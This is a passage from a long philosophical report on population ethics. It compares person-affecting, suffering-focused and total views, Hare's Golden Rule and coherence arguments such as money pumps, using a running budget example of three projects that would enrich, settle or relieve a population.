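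Gloor's rules seem to favour creating only Bobby, since that is the only option that leaves nobody with a complaint. This repeats the stale bread pattern. Thornley objects that this choice can't be for Amy's sake, because she gets no life instead of a good one. The chooser can reply that she is only trying to avoid wronging Amy, not to benefit her. That reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Bobby's extra happiness didn't count before the third option appeared.

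Wide views have a different problem. Suppose someone has two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy with welfare 1, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing with welfare 100. On a person-affecting view, she may pull the left lever, since Amy's life is good, and later pull the right one, since nobody has to create happy people. But if the levers are tied together, so that she must pull both or neither, she is choosing between Amy and Bobby. A wide view then forbids her to pull both, even though the outcome is the same as when she pulls them separately.

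She could decide that once she has created Amy, she must also create Bobby. But then a friend who is thinking of having a child would need to consider any less happy child they had decades ago, and might be obliged to have the new child because of that earlier one. They might also have to refuse to have a happy child because they once passed up the chance to have a happier one.

Thornley concludes that all person-affecting views are false and that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. An anti-realist needn't accept that requirement. She can instead ask whether the rope matters to her. It probably won't, and then she has to give up either her preference for the happier child or her neutrality about creating happy people, at least in cases like this one.

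### Two formal repairs

Meacham replaces the sum of welfare with a measure of harm. For each person in an outcome, we find the highest welfare level they could have had under any available option, counting non-existence as zero, and subtract the level they actually get:

$$H(X) = \sum_{i \in X} \Big(\max_{Y} w_i(Y) - w_i(X)\Big)$$

The right option is the one with the least total harm. A new person at +5 who couldn't have been better off adds no harm, while a new person at −5 adds 5, so the formula implies the procreation asymmetry.

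To handle the non-identity problem, Meacham changes who counts as the same person. He borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible person who suitably resembles Bob, his counterpart, is a plumber. Meacham proposes that for moral purposes we pair as many people as possible across the options. We pair people who already exist with themselves and choose the remaining pairs to keep the harm low. The 14-year-old's two possible children become counterparts, so the child at +5 is 5 points worse off than "she" could have been, and the girl should wait.

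This view can also forbid creating happy people. Suppose we can create nobody, create two people at levels 5 and 10, or create the same two people at 6 and 9. If we create them, one will be a point below the level they could have had, so creating nobody is the only option that harms no one. Meacham accepts this verdict and thinks it seems wrong only because we assume that extra options shouldn't matter. But such choices may be common. Thornley suggests that anyone in the early stages of a pregnancy with twins faces one, because time spent on one twin can't be spent on the other.

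In an online discussion of his view, Meacham considered a version about extinction, where the options are a future with three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, one with the same three people all at 2, and one with nobody. Both populated futures do one unit of harm, so the view requires the empty one. A person who is merely neutral about happy lives probably won't want an aim that requires her to prevent them.

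Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, compares options two at a time. "Necessary" people exist in both options and "contingent" people exist in only one. If option $A$ has more people than option $B$, the surplus is an "excess" number of contingent people, although no particular individuals are the excess ones. Let $N$ be the total welfare of the necessary people, $C$ that of the contingent people, and $n$ the number of contingent people. If we divide $C(A)$ in proportion to the numbers, the advantage of $A$ over $B$ is

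$$N(A) - N(B) + \frac{n_B}{n_A}\,C(A) - C(B) + \min\Big(0,\ \frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A}\,C(A)\Big)$$

In the 14-year-old's case, each option has one contingent child, so there is no excess and waiting wins by 5 points. If we compare Settle with Enrich, all 10,000 settlers are excess. Their total is positive, so they count for zero, and Enrich wins by 28,500. Settle also scores zero against doing nothing, where the report's simpler formula gave −4,000. Thomas intends this result. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The happy settlers' lives can justify creating a group that includes some miserable people, without requiring anyone to create it.

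The formula also works for risky choices if we replace the numbers and totals with their expected values. For more than two options, where the comparisons can form cycles, Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory. This version doesn't allow making existing people worse off to create good lives, which suits someone who puts existing people first. In the published version of *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, he argues that creating good lives can justify harming people but can't make harming them a requirement.

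In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer tries to solve the problem by arguing that we have a requiring reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, even if the lives are good overall. If the 14-year-old's child would suffer more than a later one, she has a reason to wait. But this view gives no reason to prefer Bobby to Amy if they would suffer equally and Bobby would just be happier.

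Anyone who adopts Thomas's repair has changed her aim. When the numbers are equal, she no longer ranks possible people second, and counts a point of welfare for one of them as much as a point for Omar. She still doesn't care how many possible people there are.

### Who is sure to exist?

In the budget example, only Settle creates people. In reality, all three projects would change who is born, as the Identity Problem implies. The blog post *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) notes that almost any action on Earth soon does so. A baby due next month is almost certain to exist whatever we decide, but a baby conceived a few years after the decision isn't. So for any decision with wide effects, the people sure to exist are roughly those alive now, and the necessitarian rule gives much the same answers as presentism.

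According to the post, the philosopher Michael Plant uses a view like this to argue for focusing on short-run benefits to long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs, but not chickens or ants. By the time a typical project helped any chickens, most of those alive now would have died and others would have hatched.

Suppose Enrich works by draining an aquifer. Three later generations of 1,000 people each will then live at +20. If nobody drains it, three generations of different people will live at +60. The loss is 3,000 times 40, or 120,000 points. On the total view, this turns Enrich's gain of 28,500 into a loss of 91,500. On the person-affecting formula that this report has been using, Enrich is still worth +28,500, because none of the later people are sure to exist and all of them have good lives. Thomas's formula gives the same loss as the total view, and Meacham's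 measure also counts against draining, which does 120,000 units of harm, while leaving the water alone does 28,500. These two repairs take account of how well people in the far future live, but not of the size of the future population.

Thomas mentions a figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity survives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that many lives is 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the 8 billion people alive today. A chooser who puts existing people first has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill those 8 billion, but the loss of future lives does not strengthen that reason.

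But the person-affecting formula counts future misery in full. If one in a thousand of those 10<sup>16</sup> lives were bad, that would be 10 trillion bad lives, over a thousand for every person alive now. Someone who followed the formula literally could spend nearly all her effort on preventing future suffering, and would hardly be putting existing people first. Thomas thinks many views with the asymmetry support sacrifices by the current generation to make bad future lives fewer and less severe. Gloor's version requires less, because minimal morality is undemanding. Someone who wants to put existing people first therefore has to decide whether to work to prevent possible misery or only to avoid causing it.

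She also gives weight to the far future because people alive today care about it, and some of them, as Gloor points out, devote most of their altruism to future generations. She would drain the aquifer if the thousand existing people didn't mind, but if draining it upset each of them by 29 points, they would lose 29,000 points in total and she would leave the water alone.

In fifty years, though, many of the people who need the water will exist. If she wants to help whoever exists at the time, she can foresee that she will then be trying to undo what she was content to do when she was young. She could instead commit herself to the people who were alive when she adopted her aim, but then she would have to keep favouring a shrinking group of old people over their grandchildren, who would by then exist too.

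## Choosing to give suffering priority

In the budget example, the Relieve project helps only 50 people and leaves them with lives that are neither good nor bad. Someone who gives suffering priority may still prefer it to making 950 people richer or creating 9,900 happy settlers, depending on what kind of priority she has in mind.

### How much priority?

The mildest version multiplies misery by a fixed weight, $k$, before adding everything up:

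$$V_k(X) = \sum_{i \in X} \max\big(0,\, w_i(X)\big) + k \sum_{i \in X} \min\big(0,\, w_i(X)\big)$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the total view. Enrich doesn't affect anyone below zero, so its value stays at 28,500. Relieve is worth 1,000$k$. Settle is worth 198,000 − 4,000$k$, because the weight applies only to the 100 miserable settlers.

| Weight on misery | Enrich | Settle | Relieve |
|---|---|---|---|
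| 1 | 28,500 | 194,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 28,500 | 158,000 | 10,000 |
| 39.6 | 28,500 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| 45 | 28,500 | 18,000 | 45,000 |

Relieve is best only when $k$ exceeds 39.6. Someone who thinks misery matters ten times as much as happiness still chooses Settle by a wide margin.

A second version gives extreme suffering absolute priority. The philosopher Clark Wolf, whose work Knutsson (2024) recommends, ranked outcomes first by how much misery they contain. He used other principles only to decide between outcomes with equal misery, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. If we apply this ordering to extreme suffering alone, we have to say where "extreme" begins. Suppose it begins at −30. The 50 people at −20 then don't count as suffering extremely, so neither Relieve nor Enrich changes the amount of extreme suffering, while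 Settle adds 100 extremely bad lives. If total welfare breaks the tie, Enrich ranks first. If "extreme" begins at −10 instead, Relieve ranks first. Whole-life numbers are a crude guide to extreme suffering, since a life at −20 might include weeks of agony.

The third version denies that happiness can make up for suffering at all. Some of its defenders grant that happiness is good in itself, and the simple formula from the start of this report, which picks Relieve, fits their view. Others deny that positive welfare exists, so they think the best a life can be is free of trouble. This view has roots in Epicurean philosophy and in Schopenhauer. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* calls such views "minimalist", because they define "better" only as the absence or reduction of bad things. On these views, a friendship can still be valuable because it prevents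 loneliness.

In an essay on his own moral view, Knutsson (2023) denies that there are any positive experiences. He still wants to make people happier, which for him means reducing their boredom, discontent and other troubles. To apply this view to the budget example, suppose a life with no troubles would be at +100 on the example's scale. If we relabel that point as zero, every level drops by 100. Enrich still gains 28,500 and Relieve still gains 1,000, but Settle now loses 806,000 because even the happy settlers are at −80. So if all troubles simply add up, someone who denies that positive welfare exists should choose Enrich. She would choose Relieve only if a point of relief for the 50 counted more than 28.5 times as much as a point for the 950. Knutsson thinks extreme suffering matters much more than mild unpleasantness, but he doesn't say how much more.

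Simple addition also has the ugly consequence that the chooser would have to prefer creating ten miserable lives to creating 2,000 nearly perfect ones. On the relabelled scale, 2,000 people at +99 add up to −2,000 points, while ten people at −40 add up to −1,400. Knutsson finds it defensible to let all bad things trade off against each other, though he doesn't do so himself, and he doubts that the issue matters much in practice. Someone who can't accept the result could combine the second and third versions, so that no number of small troubles outweighs agony.

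### Listening to people who suffer

In *Population ethics without axiology*, Gloor imagines Joanne, who promotes anti-natalism, his version of the suffering-focused view, and Marianne, who promotes the total view. Both may try to win people over, as long as they use methods acceptable in a civil society. He considers their aims equally defensible, so neither has to think the other is mistaken.

This permits Joanne's aim but gives nobody a reason to share it. Knutsson offers a more persuasive argument. Some people who have suffered terribly say that nothing good could outweigh their suffering and that they would never agree to it for any reward. Like the writer Magnus Vinding, Knutsson thinks we should side with them. Another writer, Brian Tomasik, applies a similar idea to moments within a life. He suggests that if a person in agony wouldn't agree to continue for the sake of later rewards,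 those rewards can't outweigh the agony.

Here, as in Carlsmith's story about Wilbur, we look at a life from the inside, but this time at its worst moment. But people change their minds. A patient who begs to die may be glad a year later that nobody did as she asked, so siding with her while she is in agony means going against her judgment after she recovers. A realist would want to know which of her two judgments about the agony is right. An anti-realist has to decide which one to care about more, and could reasonably care about both.

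The argument is also limited because it supports giving priority only to suffering that people find unbearable, and hardly anyone describes a toothache that way. Knutsson acknowledges that ignorance could also bias him in the other direction, because he may underrate pleasures he has never had.

### Did someone solve population ethics decades ago?

Knutsson finds population ethics much less difficult than most people who write about it do. In his 2024 essay, he says philosophers, including Wolf in the 1990s, published largely correct answers long ago. He thinks that adding beings never makes things better in itself and that the best possible population has nobody in it. In his view, others reject these answers mainly because their judgments and intuitions differ from his.

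An early exchange illustrates this. In 1968 Timothy Sprigge wrote that a view has an "absurd consequence" if it implies that having children is almost bound to be wrong. Hermann Vetter replied the following year that an adequate ethics doesn't have to permit having children. Neither had found an error in the other's reasoning. Knutsson responds similarly to Arrhenius's sixth theorem. Arrhenius thinks a good theory should satisfy General Non-Extreme Priority, but Knutsson thinks it should violate this condition, because the condition lets gains for people whose lives are already worth living make up for a loss to someone who is miserable.

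In his 2023 essay, Knutsson doesn't classify himself as a realist or an anti-realist, though talk of "correct answers" sounds realist. He says that once the empirical facts are settled, he would generally describe himself as agreeing to some degree with "this act is wrong", rather than as uncertain whether it is true. He also thinks that the positive case for any moral view, including his own, soon comes down to what a person finds reasonable.

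That is close to how Gloor describes the disagreement. But Gloor thinks a totalist's aim is as defensible as Joanne's. Knutsson thinks it is immoral to increase some people's happiness at the cost of misery for others, although he allows people some room to act on different values. An anti-realist could say either, since anti-realism doesn't require her to approve of other people's aims.

Knutsson suspects that the field looks unsolved partly because of who enters it. Someone who thinks Wolf settled the main question in 1997 has little reason to write a dissertation on it. This is plausible, but people who write at length about the priority of suffering are self-selected too. Knutsson wrote the 2023 essay while working part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering. So someone choosing an aim can't learn much by counting authors on each side.

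### A pinprick in paradise

On the simple suffering-focused view, a paradise in which one person's only experience is a pinprick is worse than no world at all. If this ranking were true and overrode everything else, anyone who could painlessly end such a paradise ought to. The extinction objection applies the same reasoning to the suffering in the real world. Wolf raised it against his own view in 1996, noting that the best way to minimize suffering in future generations might be to have no future generations. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Knutsson quotes, thinks the greatest drawback of giving absolute priority to suffering beyond some threshold is that it appears to support extinction.

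With a finite weight, a pinprick can't outweigh a good enough paradise. If $k$ is 40, one point of pain subtracts only 40 points from a paradise worth millions. The conclusion that extinction would be better is harder to avoid. The thousand existing people in the budget example together have 47,500 points of happiness and 1,000 points of misery. If $k$ is above 47.5, it would have been better if none of them had ever lived. So someone who wants to prefer Relieve to Settle, and also to be glad that this fairly fortunate population exists, needs a weight between 39.6 and 47.5.

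Christoph Fehige, who thinks that satisfied preferences have no positive value, replies to the pinprick objection that a life with no frustrated preferences is merely neutral. One small frustration takes it slightly below neutral, just as removing a glass of water makes a full barrel slightly less full. He therefore avoids the surprising claim that a pinprick could turn a very good life into a bad one, and he can explain how it could matter only a little. But the empty world still ranks higher than the paradise with a pinprick, and anyone who thinks the paradise is wonderful will deny that it was merely neutral.

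Gloor replies that minimal morality forbids destroying the paradise, but Joanne may still wish that it had never existed. The prohibition may follow from her concern about suffering or be an addition to it. The simple formula doesn't include what people want, so painlessly killing all thousand people in the budget example would count as good, because it would end the misery of the 50.

Gloor thinks the connection is closer than this suggests. He argues that an altruist's motivation gives her reason to think minimal morality is incomplete, but no reason to think it is wrong. He also thinks killing people against their will to spare them future suffering is a misapplied form of care. This makes sense if Joanne cares about suffering because she cares what people want, since the inhabitants want to stay alive.

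But Joanne counts possible people equally. If the future would contain 10 trillion bad lives, as in the earlier calculation, the people who would rather not live them outnumber the 8 billion alive today by more than a thousand to one. Her concern for what people want could then favour killing the 8 billion. A separate rule with its own authority stops her. If she cares about suffering regardless of what people want, the rule is even more clearly an addition to that concern.

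Having such a rule is not odd, since people care about more than one thing. Knutsson makes the limit part of his moral view. He thinks an empty world would be the best possible world, but he denies that reducing extreme suffering overrides everything else, and he thinks being considerate and honest matters for its own sake. He says an act can be wrong because it is manipulative, even if it reduces slightly more suffering than an honest alternative.

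That leaves cases in which the honest alternative would do far less. Knutsson considers it an advantage that his view has no central principle that could lead to monstrous conclusions. Someone who adopts it is not committed to destroying the world, but she has to judge for herself how much suffering would justify an otherwise wrongful act. Gloor's rule is stricter because it never allows an ambitious morality to override minimal morality.

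### Before anyone lives there

If the choice concerns only new populations, there are no inhabitants to protect. Gloor's reason for creating the paradise despite the pinprick was that many existing people would want it. That reason doesn't apply if the choice is whether to populate a galaxy so distant that nobody alive cares what happens there. Joanne may then leave it empty. If a totalist wanted it populated, though, she would have a reason to compromise.

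Settle is a harder case. One settler in a hundred would live at −40, which is much worse than a pinprick. The settlers would be happy in expectation, so Gloor's rule about having children seems to let others go ahead. If many existing people long to see the new place settled, Joanne might be petty to refuse to contribute, or she might have a good reason. Gloor doesn't say how much misery would make her refusal reasonable.

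Minimal morality also doesn't rule out an empty world that comes about voluntarily. People are free not to have children, and Joanne is free to persuade them not to. If she persuaded everyone, humanity would die out without anyone being killed. Vetter thought that this would end all suffering, but Knutsson points out that he seems to have forgotten about other animals.

### What prospective parents ask

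To persuade people, Joanne needs an argument that matters to someone deciding whether to have a child. Smyth (2020), in *What Is the Question to which Anti-Natalism Is the Answer?*, doubts that most philosophical arguments about procreation matter to such a person. Philosophers often ask which outcomes or possible worlds are best, but don't explain why the answer should settle a prospective parent's question, "Should I have children?"

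Smyth's main example is David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. According to Benatar, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. To explain how never existing could be better for a person, he compares two possible worlds by the interests of the person who exists in only one of them. Smyth says that no prospective parent is asking about this, and that they want to know whether they are ready, whether they could care for a child, and how a child would affect their relationship. He makes the same complaint about arguments in favour of having children, such as Anca Gheaus's claim that people might have a duty to prevent the harms of depopulation.

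Smyth thinks a moral argument must be able to move a real person to act, and that there must be some explanation of why it should outweigh her other reasons. He thinks raising a child gives many parents a more personal kind of reason, which he calls "existential grounding". An experience is existentially grounding for someone if she would wholeheartedly cite it on her deathbed as part of what made her life worthwhile. He quotes a mother who describes reading to her son by the fire in autumn, and interprets her as making peace with change and loss through her son. Smyth says this doesn't establish that she was permitted to have the child, or refute the claim that the child may suffer.

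Suppose a couple's child would have the same prospects as a settler, including a 1% chance of a life at −40. On the simple suffering-focused view, having the child makes things 0.4 points worse in expectation. If the parents are already above zero, whatever the child would add to their lives doesn't count, so the view implies that they shouldn't have the child, but it ignores most of what they were asking about.

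Smyth assumes, without defending it, that reasons must be able to move the people they apply to. Some moral realists disagree, but most anti-realists will be comfortable with this assumption. His objection is also much stronger against a theory about what everyone should do than against an aim someone has chosen. If Joanne has made reducing suffering her life goal, that goal already matters to her decision about having a child. She may also badly want a child, and the formula doesn't determine which desire she should act on.

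Smyth is less convincing when he plays down the harm that procreation can do. He points out that one more person makes almost no difference to climate change, but this doesn't apply to the child's own suffering. He also calls it a strange use of "harm" to say that we harm someone by creating them. But he says prospective parents ask themselves, among other things, whether they want to bring a child into this sort of world. The Israeli woman who asked her doctor about a genetic disease had a similar worry. Smyth himself accepts that almost nobody wants to create a child whose life would contain more suffering than good. But most parents would reject the further claim that a 1% risk of such a life is decisive.

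The people who control the budget in the running example, by contrast, have to decide whether to create 10,000 strangers, so they are actually asking which population would be best.

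## What limits the choice when there is no fact to find

Even if the people who control the budget accept that no fact makes one project the best, they may have less freedom than they thought. Anyone who uses the word "ought" may already be committed to an answer. The budget holders' preferences may be inconsistent, or may change if they think longer. And nobody can ask the 10,000 settlers who would have to live with the decision.

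### Hare's Golden Rule

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral judgments prescribe actions instead of describing moral facts. On his theory, someone who says that a person ought to do something has to prescribe the same for every relevantly similar case, including cases in which the speaker would be the one affected.

Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, applied this to people who don't exist yet. His argument runs:

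1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. It makes no moral difference whether we wish for something in the future or are glad that it happened in the past. So we should do to others what we are glad others did to us.
3. Most of us are glad that our parents conceived us and didn't end the pregnancy.
4. So, other things being equal, we should create people who would be glad to be alive.

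We can't create everyone, so Hare added a way to handle conflicts. We imagine living the lives of everyone affected, one after another in random order. Suppose a woman catches rubella while pregnant, and her child would be miserable, but she could have a healthy child later instead. Of the two children's lives, we would live only the miserable one if she continues the pregnancy and only the happy one if she ends it, so by this method she should end it.

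Hare thought that the same procedure gives a population policy. If we had to go through all the "lives or nonlives", we would add people until the next person would burden others more than she gained. That is the total view's policy, although Hare expected it to limit population fairly strictly in practice. In the budget example, going through all 11,000 actual and possible lives would lead us to choose Settle. Hare therefore reached something close to the total view, even though he denied that there are moral facts.

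A critic can deny that being glad to have been born creates a duty. Hare said that even people who aren't glad they were born wish that, if they had been going to be glad, nobody would have aborted them. But Gloor's monk may have no such wish. He can say that if he had been going to love his life, he would have loved it once he had it, but that if he had never had it, nobody would have missed it.

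The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains why Hare thought we couldn't be so detached about other people. On his theory, to suppose that I am Napoleon is to give Napoleon's preferences the weight I give my own. This works if Napoleon exists, but if Settle doesn't go ahead, there is no settler whose preferences I could take on. Hare needs me to count the preferences a settler would have had against an outcome in which she has none. Someone who puts existing people first can decline to do that and still prescribe universally. Her rule is that everyone should do well by whoever exists, and she accepts that her own parents would have done nothing wrong by staying childless.

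Hare replied that if preventing people from existing could not wrong them, performing the act would make it impossible for the act to be wrong, which would be strange. He also imagined that our bad behaviour halved the size of the next generation. If we would have done badly by that generation, he asked, how could reducing it to nobody do nothing bad to it? His critic will deny that halving the generation does badly by it, since the half who are born may have excellent lives and nothing to complain about. Hare called the matter "very perplexing" and claimed only to cast doubt on the assumption that preventing someone's existence can't harm her.

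The encyclopedia entry raises a different problem, about what people are glad of. If I am glad that the world contains more lives like mine, I have a reason to create others. But Hare also supposed that a woman could be grateful that she exists instead of someone else equally fortunate. That gratitude gives her no obvious reason to want more people.

Even someone who counts possible people need not rank populations by total welfare. If Joanne were asked to live every life in turn, she might refuse a hundred lives at −40 no matter what other lives came with them. Hare would weigh her preference by its strength, but if someone in agony insists that no reward would be enough, he overrules that person by giving the preference any finite weight.

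According to the entry, Hare's theory also allows anyone to avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgments. A budget holder could say "I want to fund Enrich" without adding that anyone ought to fund it.

### Reasons for everyone, or for one person

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists who follow Kant hold that moral obligations come from the nature of rational agency and bind every rational being, whatever she wants. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that when we decide something is worth pursuing, we treat our own capacity for rational choice as the source of its value. She concludes that we must value this capacity in ourselves and in everyone else. On her view, a member of the Mafia who acts on principles he couldn't accept as universal is failing as a rational agent, even if he enjoys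 the life he has chosen.

Critics answer that something can make valuing possible without being valuable itself. But if Korsgaard is right, her argument would rule out pushing the 50 people at −20 down to −40. It would probably also rule out creating people to serve as willing slaves, since the slaves would also have to find the principle acceptable. It is much less clear that her argument determines how many people there should be. Valuing rational beings means treating them in certain ways once they exist. If everyone chose to have no children, humanity would end without anyone treating a rational being with contempt. A Kantian might say that valuing humanity includes wanting it to continue, but that needs a further argument.

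Sharon Street defends a version of constructivism that owes more to Hume. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, on which a person has a reason to do something if their judgment that they have it "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. Since people start with different judgments, they can end up with different reasons.

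People can still make mistakes when there is no fact to find. Suppose someone is neutral about creating happy people, prefers the happier of two possible children, and doesn't care whether Thornley's levers are tied together. On Street's account, at least one of these judgments is wrong, but only because of her other values. Someone who shares her first two views but thinks it matters whether the levers are tied together may be able to keep all of his judgments.

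Critics object that, on this account, a perfectly coherent Caligula who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun does have that reason. The same applies to a coherent person who wants the 50 people to have a welfare level of −40. We can stop him, but we can't correctly say that he has misunderstood his own reasons.

### Paying to go in a circle

If coherence is the main limit on what a person has reason to do, it matters how much coherence she needs. Carlsmith separates two failures that people often confuse. Someone who resolves both to fund Settle and not to fund it has no policy at all, because she will do one or the other. She needs this kind of consistency whether or not she cares about it. Someone who prefers A+ to A, B to A+ and A to B fails in a different way, because she can act on those preferences when she chooses between two options at a time.

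The usual argument against such preferences is the money pump. Suppose a planner uses the person-affecting formula to choose among the three populations from the mere addition argument. She starts with a plan for A, and nobody has carried out any plan yet. An official offers her one change of plan at a time, and she doesn't foresee the later offers. Each change takes half a point of welfare from each of the original thousand people, 500 points in total.

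| Offer | Gain by her formula, before the fee | Level of the original thousand after the fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start with A | – | 80 |
| Swap A for A+ | 1,000 | 80.5 |
| Swap A+ for B | 9,000 | 49 |
| Swap B for A | 30,000 | 78.5 |

Each gain exceeds the fee, so she accepts all three offers. She is back at plan A, but everyone in it is 1.5 points worse off. After ten rounds they would be at 65 points.

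Carlsmith likes this argument less than he used to. He imagines an agent with cyclic preferences who answers that she will watch for such sequences. If she sees that all three options are coming, she will pick one and stick to a plan for getting it. She can still lose if she doesn't know what will be on offer, but she expects this to happen rarely and thinks the loss is small compared with accepting the repugnant conclusion.

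She adds that paying to go in a circle may sometimes be reasonable. Suppose she would rather have a moderately happy child than none, and would rather have no child than a very happy one who needed an expensive operation. But if she had a child who could benefit from the operation, she would feel obliged to pay for it. Believing that no operation exists, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it does exist and, thinking it is too late to change her mind about having the child, pays to sign up for it. Finally, she discovers that she isn't pregnant yet, and pays to avoid becoming pregnant. This has the same structure as the choice about Nora, and it isn't obvious where she went wrong.

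Money-pump arguments usually assume that an agent gives up nothing by being coherent, since she could have kept her money by refusing to trade. Carlsmith disagrees, because the agent cares about each preference in the cycle. If our planner stops at A, she turns down an improvement for everyone who exists. If she stops at A+, half the people stay at 10 when they could have been at 50. If she stops at B, the original thousand live 30 points below where they could have been. The 1,500 points in fees look small compared with these losses.

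He does think that some strong arguments for avoiding cycles don't depend on losing money, and he gives one that uses lotteries over fruit. A version with populations is a bigger problem for the planner than the money pump. Suppose she has an equal chance of A, A+ and B, and someone offers to replace A with A+, A+ with B, and B with A. Judging by her preferences between pairs, she gets something better whichever outcome comes up. But the new lottery offers the same chances as the old one, so her preferences imply that the lottery is better than itself.

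She could avoid cycles by leaving some options unranked, like the person whose critical level ranged from 14 to 18, but this carries a smaller risk. With no preference between Enrich and Settle, she might trade Enrich for Settle and then Settle for a version of Enrich worth 500 points less. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing a worse version of it, which is much easier than giving up one of her values.

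### Why make an aim coherent?

One of Gloor's readers questioned whether someone who treats morality as one life plan among others has any reason to go to this trouble. Gloor had argued for giving suffering priority because most people seem to care less and less about adding happiness as a population grows, but don't care less about adding misery. The reader noted that this leads to what Parfit called the absurd conclusion, in which a good population becomes bad just by getting larger, even if the proportions of happy and miserable people stay the same. Suppose happiness can add at most 1,000 points to a future, while each miserable life subtracts one. A million happy people and one miserable person might score 500, but a population 2,000 times as large with the same proportions would score −1,000 at best.

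Gloor wrote that it may be impossible to fit all our intuitions into one theory. A reader thought this was an arbitrary place to stop. The reader argued that if coherence matters, Gloor should deal with the absurd conclusion, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to start fitting intuitions together.

Gloor replied that a person can hold some moral principles firmly and still leave much of population ethics open. He offers the priority of suffering only as a coherent and attractive goal. Gloor answered "Exactly!" when the reader asked whether he could then just declare that his intuitions were different, leaving nothing more to discuss.

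That explains why two people can stop arguing, but not why either should want a coherent aim. Gloor's account of life goals partly explains this. Someone who looks for better ways to achieve a goal has to know what would count as better. She can leave questions open if she never has to act on them, but a person who decides how large a population will be needs an answer to the absurd conclusion. Arrhenius's suggestion that non-cognitivists may worry less about the impossibility theorems is limited in the same way, because it relies on the cases being remote, and they aren't remote for anyone who decides which populations will exist.

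Carlsmith (2023), in *Seeing more whole*, gives a reason to avoid circular preferences that doesn't depend on money or on a taste for tidy systems. He imagines someone who says on Monday that she prefers A+ to A (Utopia), on Tuesday that she prefers an enormous population of barely happy lizards to A+, and on Wednesday that she prefers Utopia to the lizards. On Thursday she says that only a crazy person would have circular preferences. Everyone likes her answers, and nobody takes her money, but nobody can be the agent she has described. Later she may laugh at people who worry about future generations because she thinks her own policy has no uncomfortable implications, when in fact she has no such policy.

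Carlsmith says it helped him to consider what he cared about in each principle and admit that he couldn't have all of it. He ended up liking the step from A+ to B less than before, which he might not have noticed if he had simply dismissed the whole argument.

He sees a related drawback in the view that one's values are just a mess. Someone who holds this view is less likely to follow a principle to a terrible conclusion, but she also knows less about what she is doing. A total utilitarian can at least say what she is working for. This seems especially important when decisions add up. A planner who judges each round of the mere addition argument by itself, and finds each one sensible, ends up with 32,000 people at a level of 7. She may never have wanted that outcome, and she could have foreseen it by looking at the whole series before starting.

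This gives a chooser a reason to examine her aim, but it doesn't tell her which part to give up. Carlsmith grants that the reason depends on a motivation someone could lack. A person who doesn't care what her choices add up to won't be persuaded.

### Which version of her should decide?

Someone who can't tell which of her preferences to give up might defer to the person she would be after long reflection. Hare took a similar idea from the philosopher Richard Brandt, that rational people follow the preferences they would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody could determine what a person would want if she were indefinitely informed, and that the idea gives others much room for paternalism.

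There may also be no single answer to find. Suppose Vera, who controls the budget, plans to read everything on the subject. If she starts with Wilbur's machine, she comes to see creation as a gift, treats Thornley's levers as confirmation, and later reads the testimony of people in agony as a reason for safeguards. If she starts with the testimony, she sees creation as a gamble with somebody else's life. If she starts with Narveson, she sees neither a gift nor anyone to receive it. All three versions of Vera end up having read the same works, knowing the same facts and having coherent preferences, yet one chooses Settle, another Relieve and the third Enrich.

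Vera could let the versions vote. With one vote each, Enrich beats Settle two to one, because the suffering-focused and person-affecting versions both rank Settle last. Enrich also beats Relieve two to one. But if votes are weighted by how many reading orders produce each version, and most produce the totalist, Settle wins. Her present values don't determine how many reading orders to count, or whether a month spent with suffering patients should count as one experience or thirty.

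She could instead act only on what all three versions accept. They agree that Relieve is better than doing nothing, and presumably that nobody should push the 50 down to −40. That rules out a lot but doesn't rank the three projects. Or she could follow the version most like her present self, but she reflected because she didn't trust her present self to decide.

Carlsmith suspects that people who appeal to their values on reflection often assume that they already have a complete set of preferences hidden inside them, "like the tree inside a seed". In his second essay, he says that we partly discover and partly decide what we value. On that view, if Vera's possible selves disagree, she has to decide which of them to become. She can have reasons for her choice, such as trusting conclusions she reached slowly more than those she reached in tears. But these are still her present reasons, and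 someone else might put more trust in conclusions reached in tears.

Reflection may turn out to be more decisive than this. Gloor's reader pointed out that population ethics is a young subject, so we would expect people to disagree now even if they will eventually agree. Gloor answered that we would also expect disagreement if there were nothing to agree on. We can't tell from today's disagreement which of them is right. Even if Gloor is right, reflection can correct mistakes. If Vera rejected the repugnant conclusion only because she was picturing miserable lives, every well-informed version of her will have dropped that mistake.

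### The settlers didn't choose it

Vera's reflection concerns her own values, but Settle would create 10,000 people who had no part in it. Someone who takes up sailing and hates it can sell the boat, but if Vera funds Settle, 100 people will live at −40 because of an aim she adopted. "I wanted there to be more good lives" seems a poor justification to give one of them. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about anti-realists who dismiss ethical arguments and do whatever they want, since a slaveholder could have done the same. He expects that anti-realists can make sense of getting such things wrong, but admits that this is harder for them than for realists.

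When we call a choice "personal", as with the wish to live forever, we may mean that no fact settles it or that it is nobody else's business. In population ethics, anti-realism supports at most the first claim, and the objection shows that the second is false. A realist also has to face the settler at −40. She can say that she did what was best, but that won't comfort the settler much, and it is false if she was wrong about the moral facts.

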